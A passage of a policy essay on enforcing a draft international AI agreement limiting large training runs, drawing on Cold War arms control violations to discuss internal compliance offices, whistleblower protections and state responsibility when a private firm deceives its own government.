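Some remedies work inside the violating country. The American Defense Department has checked its programmes against arms control treaties since the 1970s, but Podvig said legal oversight had never been a strength of the Russian military. A review like the American one might well stop a violation that grows out of momentum, because someone would compare the plan with the treaty before work began. For AI, the draft by Scher and colleagues provides for a national agency that keeps in touch with researchers, and suggests placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations.

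Such an office needs to be able to appeal to someone other than the people who want the project. At Krasnoyarsk, Votintsev's officers had nobody they could appeal to against Ustinov. An AI firm's compliance staff would be in much the same position if they reported only to the executive in charge of training, as would a government's inspectors if they worked for the ministry paying for the model. An internal office is nearly useless against a leader who has ordered the breach himself.

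Whistleblowers could help in that case if they can reach someone outside the country. The draft agreement would forbid retaliation, cancel secrecy contracts that prevent disclosures, and offer asylum to informants and their families. Baker and colleagues add anonymous reports, financial rewards and regular meetings between employees and inspectors. If a firm had deceived its own government, a domestic channel would be enough to inform that government, and employees might be more willing to use it because they would not feel they were betraying their country.

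The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason for caution about relying on insiders to reveal a breach. Thousands of people worked in it, yet the convention had been in force for 14 years when Pasechnik defected. AI researchers in open societies can resign and speak much more easily than he could. But large workforces may become less of a safeguard, since Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce how many people a developer needs, and so how many could talk.

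International law already distinguishes between government agencies and private companies. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A Soviet ministry that broke a treaty without the Politburo's knowledge would still have put the Soviet Union in breach. A private company's conduct normally counts as the state's only if the state directed or controlled it, or later adopted it as its own. A treaty can set a stricter rule, as the 1967 Outer Space Treaty does by making states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies.

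The draft AI agreement is slightly unclear about whether a government is in breach when its own firm deceives it. One article obliges each party "to not permit" runs above the limit, while another obliges it to prevent the development of superintelligence on its territory. A deceived government could argue that it had not permitted the run, but it would find it harder to argue that it had met its duty of prevention. Under the stricter reading, ignorance is a poor excuse, so governments have a reason to inspect their firms closely. But a government that discovers a violation late also has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting the firm would mean admitting its own breach. A lighter penalty for governments that report promptly and stop the run would reduce that temptation, though the other parties would still have to decide whether the government had only just found out.
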